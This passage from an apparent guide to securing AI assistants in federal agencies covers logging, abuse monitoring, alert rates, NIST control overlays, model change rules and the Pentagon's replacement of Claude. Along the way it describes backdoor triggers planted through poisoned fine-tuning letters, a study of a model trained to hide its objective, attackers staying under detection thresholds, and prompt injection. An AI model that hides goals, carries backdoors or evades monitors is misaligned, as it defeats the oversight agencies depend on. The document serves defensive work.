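The log also affects Dana's privacy. Federal employees generally see a notice at login that the agency monitors its systems, so she can't expect her prompts to be private from security staff, but that is a poor reason to show them to her supervisor. She might ask the assistant how to report the supervisor for fraud, or paste in a message about her own illness. If the agency retrieves log entries by a person's name, the log may be a system of records under the Privacy Act, which requires a published notice of what it holds and who may receive it. The office should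 decide beforehand how the log may be used, and it shouldn't allow measuring how fast Dana writes unless the agency has openly decided to do that.

### Who looks for misuse

In the newest version of its Azure Government documentation, Microsoft leaves abuse monitoring partly to the customer, as it did in 2025. The documentation doesn't list which monitoring features are missing, so an agency has to ask Microsoft.

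The commercial version includes abuse monitoring that the government version may lack. Software looks for repeated signs of abuse and may select a sample of a customer's prompts and answers. Another AI model reviews the sample, and Microsoft employees may look at flagged cases. They retrieve individual requests by number, from secure workstations, after a manager approves. Microsoft warns that detection may be less accurate without human review. An agency could set up the same process with its own staff, which would also keep CUI away from the vendor's reviewers.

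In any case, Microsoft's reviewers would be looking for breaches of its product terms. A clerk who politely asks about Lee's suspension doesn't breach those terms or trigger a filter for violent or hateful text, and only the agency knows that the clerk has no role in the case.

Agents increase the agency's share of the logging work because there are tool calls to log as well as answers. They became available in Azure Government in September 2026. Microsoft's assurance that no Azure OpenAI feature enabled there stored customer data dates from 2025, before agents were available. In the commercial service, some features used to build agents save message histories, so an agency should find out whether its own agents do too.

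OpenAI gives government customers its Compliance API, which lets an organization export ChatGPT conversations to its own monitoring tools. Agency staff still have to connect those tools and review the results. An agency that builds its own application on OpenAI's models should have the application log queries itself, because OpenAI can't see which agency files the application's search considered or whose permissions it applied.

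### A thousand alerts a day

Suppose an invented department runs an assistant that receives 100,000 queries a day, 10 of them hostile. Its detector catches 90% of hostile queries and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. The daily alerts are

true alerts: 10 × 0.9 = 9
false alerts: 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000.

Only 9 of about 1,009 daily alerts, or 0.9%, are real. If each alert takes five minutes to check, the department needs 84 hours of work a day, or more than ten full-time analysts, to find nine hostile queries. The analysts would probably start closing alerts without reading them.

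Catching all ten hostile queries would raise the share of alerts that are real to only 1%. Reducing false alarms would raise it much more.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Real alerts a day | Share that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 10 | 9 | 47% |

A detector that good may not exist, but the department can combine weak alerts. Suppose 5,000 people each make 20 queries a day, one account sends all ten hostile queries, and analysts review only people with at least four alerts in a day. If false alarms are independent, an honest user has about a 0.004% chance of reaching four, so the rule wrongly flags roughly one person every five days. The attacker would almost certainly reach four.

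In practice, false alarms aren't independent. A specialist who handles threats between colleagues may set off the detector with every letter, so the department should compare people with others who do the same job. An attacker can also spread ten queries over ten days to keep the count low. Some events should trigger an alert even if they happen only once, such as the assistant contacting an address outside its list or someone loading an adapter without a release signature. These events should have few innocent explanations and produce few alerts.

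M-26-14 measures progress partly by how much of its minimum list an agency's alerts cover, and requires at least 70% coverage at Level 3. It also asks for "actionable" alerts and regular tuning, but an agency under deadline pressure could still raise its coverage by turning on rules that produce alerts its analysts have no time to investigate.

### What monitoring has caught and missed

Intruders broke into a federal agency's network in July 2024 through a flaw in GeoServer, a program for sharing maps, and remained undetected for three weeks, according to a September 2025 CISA advisory. The agency's security software had produced an alert during that time, but staff weren't reviewing its alerts continuously, a problem that a better detector wouldn't have fixed.

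AI companies have caught some large operations by examining many requests together. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that it had detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using Claude to attack about 30 organizations. The group had divided the work into small tasks that each looked innocent, and it broke into a few of its targets before Anthropic stopped it.

Anthropic had similarly mixed results against the campaigns to copy Claude. It exposed the first of them in February 2026, but Alibaba's much larger campaign ran from May to July, when Anthropic already knew what such a campaign looked like. Published examples of stopping an operation early are harder to find than examples of recognizing one.

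These cases include only attacks that somebody eventually noticed, so they can't supply a real value for the 90% in the example above. Results also vary between organizations. *CISA identifies security hurdles that led to very different results* (Geller, 2026) reports that two attacks simulated by CISA turned out very differently. Those exercises tested ordinary networks, but an agency can test its assistant in the same way. If testers send 50 varied hostile queries on different days and the analysts catch all of them, the agency can be about 95% confident that the analysts would miss no more than 6% of similar queries. They could still miss a much larger share of attacks of a kind the testers didn't think of.

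### What a log can prove

An intact log can establish that Owen's account started job ft-0319, that the job used 5,000 approved letters, and that two officers released the result. It is weaker evidence that Owen was at the keyboard, because someone may have stolen his session. Investigators would also check his identity card, his laptop and whether he was in the building.

The retrieved-documents field shows that Lee's memo was in the prompt, but not that the model used it. The model might have ignored the memo or drawn the same fact from its training. A missing record is also weak evidence that no query was made, because the agency's log won't contain queries that a thief runs on a copy of the adapter at home.

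The training record cannot show whether the new weights contain a backdoor. Every hash could match and every approval could be genuine even if a hundred of the approved letters contained a trigger. Rerunning the job from the recorded inputs might reveal that someone swapped the adapter afterwards, though small differences in hardware arithmetic can prevent an exact match. If the letters were poisoned, an exact rerun would reproduce the backdoor.

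A 2025 experiment suggests that the training data is worth keeping for this reason. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a concealed aim and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams with access to the weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only query the model, failed. A team that had saved only prompts and answers would also have to investigate without the weights or training data. The aim in the experiment affected much of the model's behaviour, so a backdoor with a rare trigger might be harder to find.

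The log becomes much more useful once somebody finds the trigger phrase. The dataset list shows which letters contain the phrase and who wrote them, and the adapter's hash shows when the bad version was in use. With both officers' approval, the vault can search the encrypted prompts internally and return only the matching request numbers, which would tell the office which disciplinary cases to reopen.

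## How the control baseline changes, and when a changed model needs a new decision

If Dana's office finds a trigger phrase in adapter 7, it has to replace the adapter, and somebody must decide whether the existing ATO covers the new one. The authorizing official approved the assistant against the moderate control baseline, which NIST wrote for ordinary computer systems. The office needs to know how those controls apply to model weights, and how much a model can change before the official must review it again.

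### How NIST builds an overlay

An overlay can add controls to a baseline, change their wording, explain how they apply, or fill in values that a control leaves to the agency, such as how often to scan. In its January 2026 outline for predictive AI, NIST builds one in three stages:

1. It starts from AI 100-2, its catalogue of attacks on machine learning, and matches the attacks to controls that could prevent or detect them.
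2. It marks the controls an organization should already have, assuming that the whole moderate baseline is in place.
3. It adjusts each control for the way people will use the system, and notes when in the model's life it applies.

For example, NIST matches membership inference (NISTAML.033 in the catalogue) to control SC-7(10), which covers exfiltration, or taking information out of a system without permission. The moderate baseline doesn't include that control, so the overlay adds it, with guidance on what exfiltration from a model looks like.

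The outline works through 11 controls in this way, of which five are already in the baseline.

| Control | Subject | In the moderate baseline? | What NIST adds for a predictive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| AC-6 | Least privilege | Yes | Limit pipelines, services and agents as well as people |
| CM-2 | Baseline configuration | Yes | Include models, data pipelines and machine-learning libraries |
| CM-4 | Impact analyses | Yes | Check how a change affects the model's behaviour |
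| RA-5 | Vulnerability scanning | Yes | Scan after significant changes to the model or pipeline |
| SI-4(2) | Automated monitoring | Yes | Look for poisoning, evasion and attempts to extract the model |
| SA-11(2) | Threat modelling by developers | No | Track weaknesses in the model, datasets and tools |
| SA-15(1) | Quality metrics | No | Don't deploy a model that misses its targets |
| SA-15(8) | Reuse of threat information | No | Apply lessons from earlier models |
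| SC-5(3) | Detecting denial of service | No | Watch for uncontrolled queries and runaway retraining |
| SC-7(10) | Preventing exfiltration | No | Stop information leaving through use of the model |
| SI-3(8) | Detecting unauthorized commands | No | Check incoming data for system commands |

NIST left the requirement unchanged in all 11 controls. For RA-5 it suggests when to scan, and for the others it edits only the discussion, the explanatory text under a requirement. Assessors test a system against the requirements and use the discussion as a guide. The overlay would therefore change an agency's obligations mainly through the six controls it adds.

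The work is at an early stage. NIST names 48 more controls that it might include, from differential privacy to automatic voltage regulation, but hasn't tailored them. The outline also matches some controls to attacks only roughly. For example, it links SC-5(3), which is about denial of service, to model extraction but not to any attack on availability.

The assumption of a moderate baseline may also change, and NIST asked reviewers for alternatives. That baseline suits the personnel assistant, which is a moderate system, but a chatbot that answers only from the public handbook might be a low-impact system. The low baseline has 149 controls and enhancements and the moderate one has 287, so the chatbot's owners would have to add 138 before starting on the AI controls.

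### Two controls before and after tailoring

Under AC-6 in the SP 800-53 catalogue, an agency gives users, and programs acting for them, only the access they need for their work. An assessor who read this in the ordinary way would check the list of accounts in Dana's office to make sure specialists aren't administrators. The search program's service account might pass because indexing requires access to every document, even though answering questions through the same account exposes Lee's memo.

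The tailored version makes this easier to notice. NIST extends least privilege to "non-human identities", including AI agents, and suggests separate accounts for training pipelines, inference services and monitoring agents. The indexing program and the answering program would then have different accounts, and only the first could read everything. NIST also expects access to change during a model's life. A training job that could read 5,000 letters in November should lose that access when it finishes, so the assessor would have to check when each account had access as well as which accounts had it.

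SC-7(10) changes more. In the catalogue, it requires an agency to prevent exfiltration and test for it at intervals the agency chooses. A typical test would send a file of invented Social Security numbers to an outside address to see whether the network blocks it. The personnel assistant could pass that test and still tell Lee's colleague about the travel card, because an answer that reveals the card looks like any other answer.

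After tailoring, exfiltration includes information that escapes through normal use of the application, such as training data or details of the model. NIST wants testers to look for places where an attacker could enter text that helps extract more of this information. It cites a finding from AI 100-2 that extraction works better when the attacker already knows more. Dana's office could test for this by prompting the adapter with the standard wording of a suspension letter and trying to recover planted phone numbers. NIST sets no fixed interval for these tests, but says their frequency should depend on how sensitive the data is and how critical the system is.

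An office that fine-tunes on disciplinary letters should apply SC-7(10) during training as well as during deployment and maintenance. The outline leaves out training because it assumes ordinary IT methods may be enough to prevent exfiltration during development. That may be true of a predictive model trained on sensor readings, but this office's training environment holds both the letters and the new adapter, and an engineer like Owen works there every day.

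### The missing drafts

The overlays are to appear as five NIST reports:

- 8605: overview and method
- 8605A: using and fine-tuning predictive AI
- 8605B: adapting and using generative AI
- 8605C: controls for AI developers
- 8605D: single agents and groups of agents

NIST first aimed to publish a draft for comment early in fiscal year 2026, which began in October 2025. In its January outline, NIST moved the target for the first two volumes to the third quarter, which ended on June 30, 2026. The COSIS project page, last updated on October 20, lists nothing newer than the outline, so both volumes missed the fiscal year.

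Dana's office needs 8605B most, but NIST has given no specific date for it. NIST plans to release the later volumes during 2026 and 2027, and hopes to finish the series in 2027 if it has the resources. Until 8605B is released, the office can use parts of the predictive outline, but the outline is poorly suited to prompt injection. The nearest control is SI-3(8), which NIST compares to filtering out database commands. Software can recognize database commands because they follow a fixed grammar, but a planted instruction to a language model can be an ordinary sentence.

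Agencies don't have to use the overlays, even after NIST finishes them, but an authorizing official can make one binding on a particular system by requiring it in the security plan.

### Three lists of controls

Two other lists already cover generative models, one in DoD's guide and the other in *SAFE-AI* (Kressel, Perrella and colleagues, 2025). *SAFE-AI* selects 100 controls from SP 800-53 that matter especially for AI. MITRE published the framework as its own view, not as government policy.

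| | NIST | DoD | Kressel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | Predictive AI at moderate impact | Any AI system that DoD uses or that others run for it | AI-enabled systems of every kind |
| How the list is arranged | By control, with attack numbers | By stage of life, and by infrastructure or model | By threat, and by environment, platform, model or data |
| Binding force | None | Advice, though every system needs authorization | None |
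| Fine-tuning | Controls for training and maintenance | Controls for training; teams decide in advance when to retrain | A model that changes after exposure to sensitive data becomes sensitive |

DoD's lists are the most practical for dividing the work, because they show whether the host's administrators or the model's developers should consider each control. They include six of the 11 controls that NIST works through. They omit SC-7(10), although it may still apply to a DoD system through CNSSI 1253. DoD does suggest CM-5(4), dual authorization for changes.

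DoD divides the controls by stage, which can mislead a team that is changing a live model. It lists CM-3 (change control), CM-4 (impact analyses) and SI-7 (integrity checks) for development but not for deployment and use. Replacing adapter 7 belongs to both stages, so the team should read both lists.

*SAFE-AI* is more useful to an assessor. For a threat such as the loss of a model, Kressel and colleagues name controls for each part of the system and describe the remaining risk. For instance, access controls don't stop an insider who already has access. The paper also includes interview questions for each control, so an assessor who has never examined a model knows what to ask its developers.

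Software teams often copy a production system to a test machine to reproduce a fault. Under the rule that a model tuned on sensitive data is itself sensitive, they can't copy a model tuned on production records to a less protected test machine, even if they don't copy the records.

### New controls, or new readings of old ones

Kressel and colleagues argue that current risk frameworks don't fully cover AI, and that assessors trained on ordinary systems may overlook threats particular to it. But they propose only new questions about existing controls, not new controls. NIST's outline does much the same, though it invites reviewers to suggest controls that SP 800-53 lacks. Both sides of the argument start from the same catalogue and disagree about how broadly its controls can be interpreted.

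Interpreting existing controls to cover AI systems is practical because assessors know the controls and agencies have tools that track them. The wording is also often broad enough to apply to AI. For example, "prevent the exfiltration of information" covers a model's answer as well as a file on a memory stick.

Broad wording is a weakness because old evidence can satisfy it. One assessor might accept a firewall test for SC-7(10), while another, applying the same wording, might demand an extraction test on the adapter. SI-7 has a similar weakness, since an adapter trained on poisoned letters can pass every integrity check.

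A new control would help only if agencies could meet it. They couldn't meet "Detect all backdoors in model weights", because nobody has a reliable test, and officials would sign exceptions instead. They could meet a rule that only people allowed to read every training document may use the tuned model, because software can check it against access lists. No control in SP 800-53 contains this rule. AC-16, on security attributes, lets an agency attach a label to a model but doesn't explain how to determine the label. That gap looks worth filling with a new enhancement. NIST still adds to the catalogue, most recently with three entries on software development and updates in August 2025.

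### What counts as a significant change

Under federal rules, the need for a new decision generally depends on whether a change affects risk, not on whether the model is new. NIST's guide to the Risk Management Framework, SP 800-37, calls a change significant if it is likely to substantively affect a system's security or privacy. The authorizing official can then have assessors retest the affected controls or make a new authorization decision.

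DoD's position is similar, and the official makes the final decision on whether an added model needs a new authorization. DoD also wants teams to set the conditions for retraining before the system goes into use, and to run vulnerability and code scans whenever they add a model. The guide doesn't apply retroactively to systems already running, but DoD expects organizations to use it in their annual control reviews. An older assistant should therefore be reviewed against the guide within about a year, even if nobody changes it.

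FedRAMP separately addresses what a cloud provider must tell its customers. Its 2025 rules on significant change notifications sort changes into four types.

| Type of change | Example | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Routine recurring | An ordinary patch | No formal notice |
| Adaptive | Adding a model to an approved AI service without exposing customer data to new services | Notify customers within 10 business days after finishing |
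| Transformative | A new AI feature that trains on federal customer data | Notify customers 30 and 10 business days before starting, and again afterwards |
| Change of impact level | Moving a service from moderate to high | Undergo a new assessment |

The 2026 rules still use the transformative category. An agency should check which notice periods now apply to its provider's class of certification.

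Going by the 2025 rules' example of an adaptive change, a vendor could add a new model, make it the default and tell Dana's agency two weeks later, so the agency's official would have had no chance to object. An office that can't accept this needs a contract that lets it stay on a fixed version.

### Four changes to the personnel assistant

The table applies these rules to four changes the office might make or receive. The last column gives reasonable defaults that the official could approve in advance, so that the office doesn't have to argue about each case.

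| Change | What may be different | Controls to review first | Likely decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vendor updates the base model | Behaviour | CM-4, RA-5 | Test it; no new authorization |
| The office trains a new adapter on similar letters | Behaviour, memorized details | CM-3, SI-7, SC-7(10) | Normal release; no new authorization |
| The office retrains on more sensitive files | Permitted users, impact level, possibly classification | AC-3, RA-2, RA-3 | The official decides before training starts |
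| The office connects a new tool | What the assistant can read or change | CA-3, AC-6, SC-7 | The official decides if the tool can write data or reach outside the boundary |

The vendor's update is the hardest to evaluate because the office didn't choose the changes and may not know what they are. NIST warns that even minor configuration changes could significantly alter a predictive model's behaviour. The office should rerun its own questions on every version, but small differences can be hard to interpret. Suppose the old version failed 3 of 400 test questions and the new one fails 9 others, so that the versions differ on 12 questions. If both were equally reliable, each of the 12 would be as likely to go against one as the other. The chance that at least 9 would go against the new version is

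(220 + 66 + 12 + 1) / 4,096 ≈ 7%.

That is a reason to write more questions like those nine and retest before switching, but it is not yet good evidence that the new version is worse.

Gradual decline is easier to miss. If each monthly update fails two more questions than the last, no single comparison looks alarming, but after a year the assistant fails 24 more questions, or 6% of the set. The office should therefore compare each version with both its predecessor and the version the official originally reviewed.

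A new adapter can usually go through the office's normal release process, with its tests and two approvals, because the official has already accepted the risk of an adapter trained on this kind of letter for this group of users. If the new letters come from another office, the access lists may differ, and fewer people might be allowed to use the adapter.

If the office adds employees' medical files when it retrains the adapter, the system may stay at the moderate baseline, but far fewer specialists would be allowed to use the result. Adding unclassified files about undercover employees would move the whole system to the high baseline, which has 370 controls and enhancements, 83 more than the moderate one. If any of the files are Secret, the training can't happen on Dana's network. The official has to decide before training starts, because a review of the finished adapter would come too late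 to keep the information out of the weights.

Connecting a tool doesn't change the model's weights, so a team that reviews only the model might find nothing to assess. A tool that reads public leave tables inside the boundary needs little more than a configuration review. If the tool connects to another agency's system, the office needs an agreement under CA-3, and the official should see test results for the assistant with the tool attached. Tests of the model alone won't show what a planted instruction could do through the tool.

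### Continuous authorization

A fixed three-year authorization is awkward for a system whose model changes every few months. DoD allows some systems a continuous ATO, which stays in force as long as the organization keeps monitoring the controls, actively defends the system and builds its software through an approved secure process. DoD acknowledged in July 2025 that it still had to define the criteria for AI systems.

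The criteria will need to cover the assistant's behaviour, because a monitoring dashboard can show that every server is patched and that the adapter's hash matches the approved one while the assistant leaves appeal rights out of letters. The office could run a few hundred test questions each night and send the results to the dashboard. The official would also need to set a failure rate at which the office must return to the previous version.

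In September 2025, the Department of War announced a Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct to replace its version of the Risk Management Framework, which it criticized for relying on static checklists and manual work. The construct's five phases are design, build, test, onboard and operations. Automated monitoring begins in the onboard phase, and one of the construct's ten principles is "constant ATO posture".

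The announcement has no specific rules for AI, and it's unclear where a retrained model belongs in the sequence. Restarting at design would make small updates take far too long, but a model that stayed in operations could skip the test phase. A sensible reading would be that every new set of weights goes back to test, and the system returns to design only when its purpose, data or connections change.

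Breaking Defense's *DoD issues replacement for risk management framework* quotes Georgianna Shea of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, who saw the construct as mainly existing processes under a new name. She noted that the build phase had no measurable targets yet. She also worried that cybersecurity staff with the power to disconnect systems in real time might cut off something a mission needs.

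Her last objection matters less for Dana's office, which can manage without its assistant for an afternoon, than for a unit whose model sorts intelligence during an operation. That unit needs a fallback its staff have already tested.

### Replacing Claude on classified systems

The Defense Department had to make this kind of change quickly in 2026, when a contract dispute led it to remove Anthropic's Claude models. The department wanted to use the models for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use them for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans.

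Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that Secretary Pete Hegseth formally determined on March 3 that using Claude in the department's systems presented a significant supply-chain risk. Three days later, the chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products as soon as practical, and within 180 days at most.

Anthropic challenged the decision in two courts because the department had relied on two laws. It argued that the designation was arbitrary, unconstitutional and beyond the department's authority, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). A judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful in August. On September 25, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other 2–1, ruling that the department had enough support for its finding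 of a national-security risk. Anthropic disagreed with the ruling and was considering further review.

The 180 days ended on September 2. On September 10, the department's Emil Michael told Vincent and other reporters that about 90% of the classified work had moved, and that the work on Palantir's software had moved months earlier. The department had stopped using Anthropic's tools by October 5, according to *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026), a BBC report in Prensa Libre. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026) attributes the delay to Claude being part of several systems. These dates suggest a delay of roughly one month, though that article gives about two.

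*Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said in October that the replacement had no operational impact. Palantir supplies one of the main systems involved, so he had good access to the facts but also a reason to present them positively. His statement is encouraging but doesn't replace test results that compare the old and new models on the same work.

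Several parts of such a change take time even when the new model is ready. Staff first have to find every program that calls the old model, including programs that contractors built. DoD's lists apply CM-8, the control for component inventories, to models as well as infrastructure, and an inventory that records which model each program uses would shorten the search. An adapter trained for one base model won't work on a different one, so the office has to train a replacement. It can do that with its approved training letters if it kept them, but if it kept only the adapter, it has to start again. Staff must also retest the standing instructions, since wording that kept one model within its role may not work on another.

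The department's approach to authorization probably made the switch easier, since the host can keep its ATO while assessors review the new model, but the deadline still put pressure on that review. An order to remove a model on supply-chain grounds doesn't make its replacement safe. Instead of approving the replacement without adequate review, an official can authorize it with conditions and record the missing tests, move the least critical work first, or let an office work without a model for a while. Any agency could rehearse by asking its staff what would stop working if they had to remove a particular model within a month.

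### Disposing of weights

After replacing a model, the agency has to dispose of the old one. DoD's definition of disposal covers the weights, data, test results and containers as well as the hardware. For storage devices, DoD refers to a National Security Agency manual that calls for grinding solid-state drives into particles of about 2 millimetres. In the cloud, if every copy was encrypted, the agency can destroy the encryption keys instead, as it can for logged conversations.

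The training data determines how carefully the agency must dispose of weights. The public base model in Dana's office needs no special care, but adapter 7 may contain parts of 5,000 personnel letters, so it needs the same treatment as the letters. Some software merges an adapter into the base weights to make the model run faster. The merged file may still have the public model's name, and a clean-up that searches only for adapters would miss it.

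Other copies can remain on the test team's machines, in backups, among the versions saved partway through training, and on the production server as the fallback. Staff can find exact copies by searching for the adapter's hash, which is in the signed training record. Merged or compressed versions have different hashes, so the office needs a record of each conversion to find them.

The office should delay disposal when an adapter may be evidence, for example if investigators suspect that Owen planted a backdoor in adapter 7. The office should then remove the adapter from the list of versions the server will accept and keep one encrypted copy offline that two people must unlock together. It can destroy that copy when the investigation ends and the records officer confirms that no retention rule or lawsuit requires keeping it.

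If a vendor hosts the tuned model, the agency can't wipe the drives itself, but it can destroy the encryption key if it controls that key. Otherwise, the contract should set a deadline for deleting the adapter, its training files and their backups, and require written confirmation. On Marcus's network, the vendor may want its proprietary weights back when the contract ends. The agency can't release drives that have held Secret information, so the vendor will have to accept proof that the agency destroyed them.
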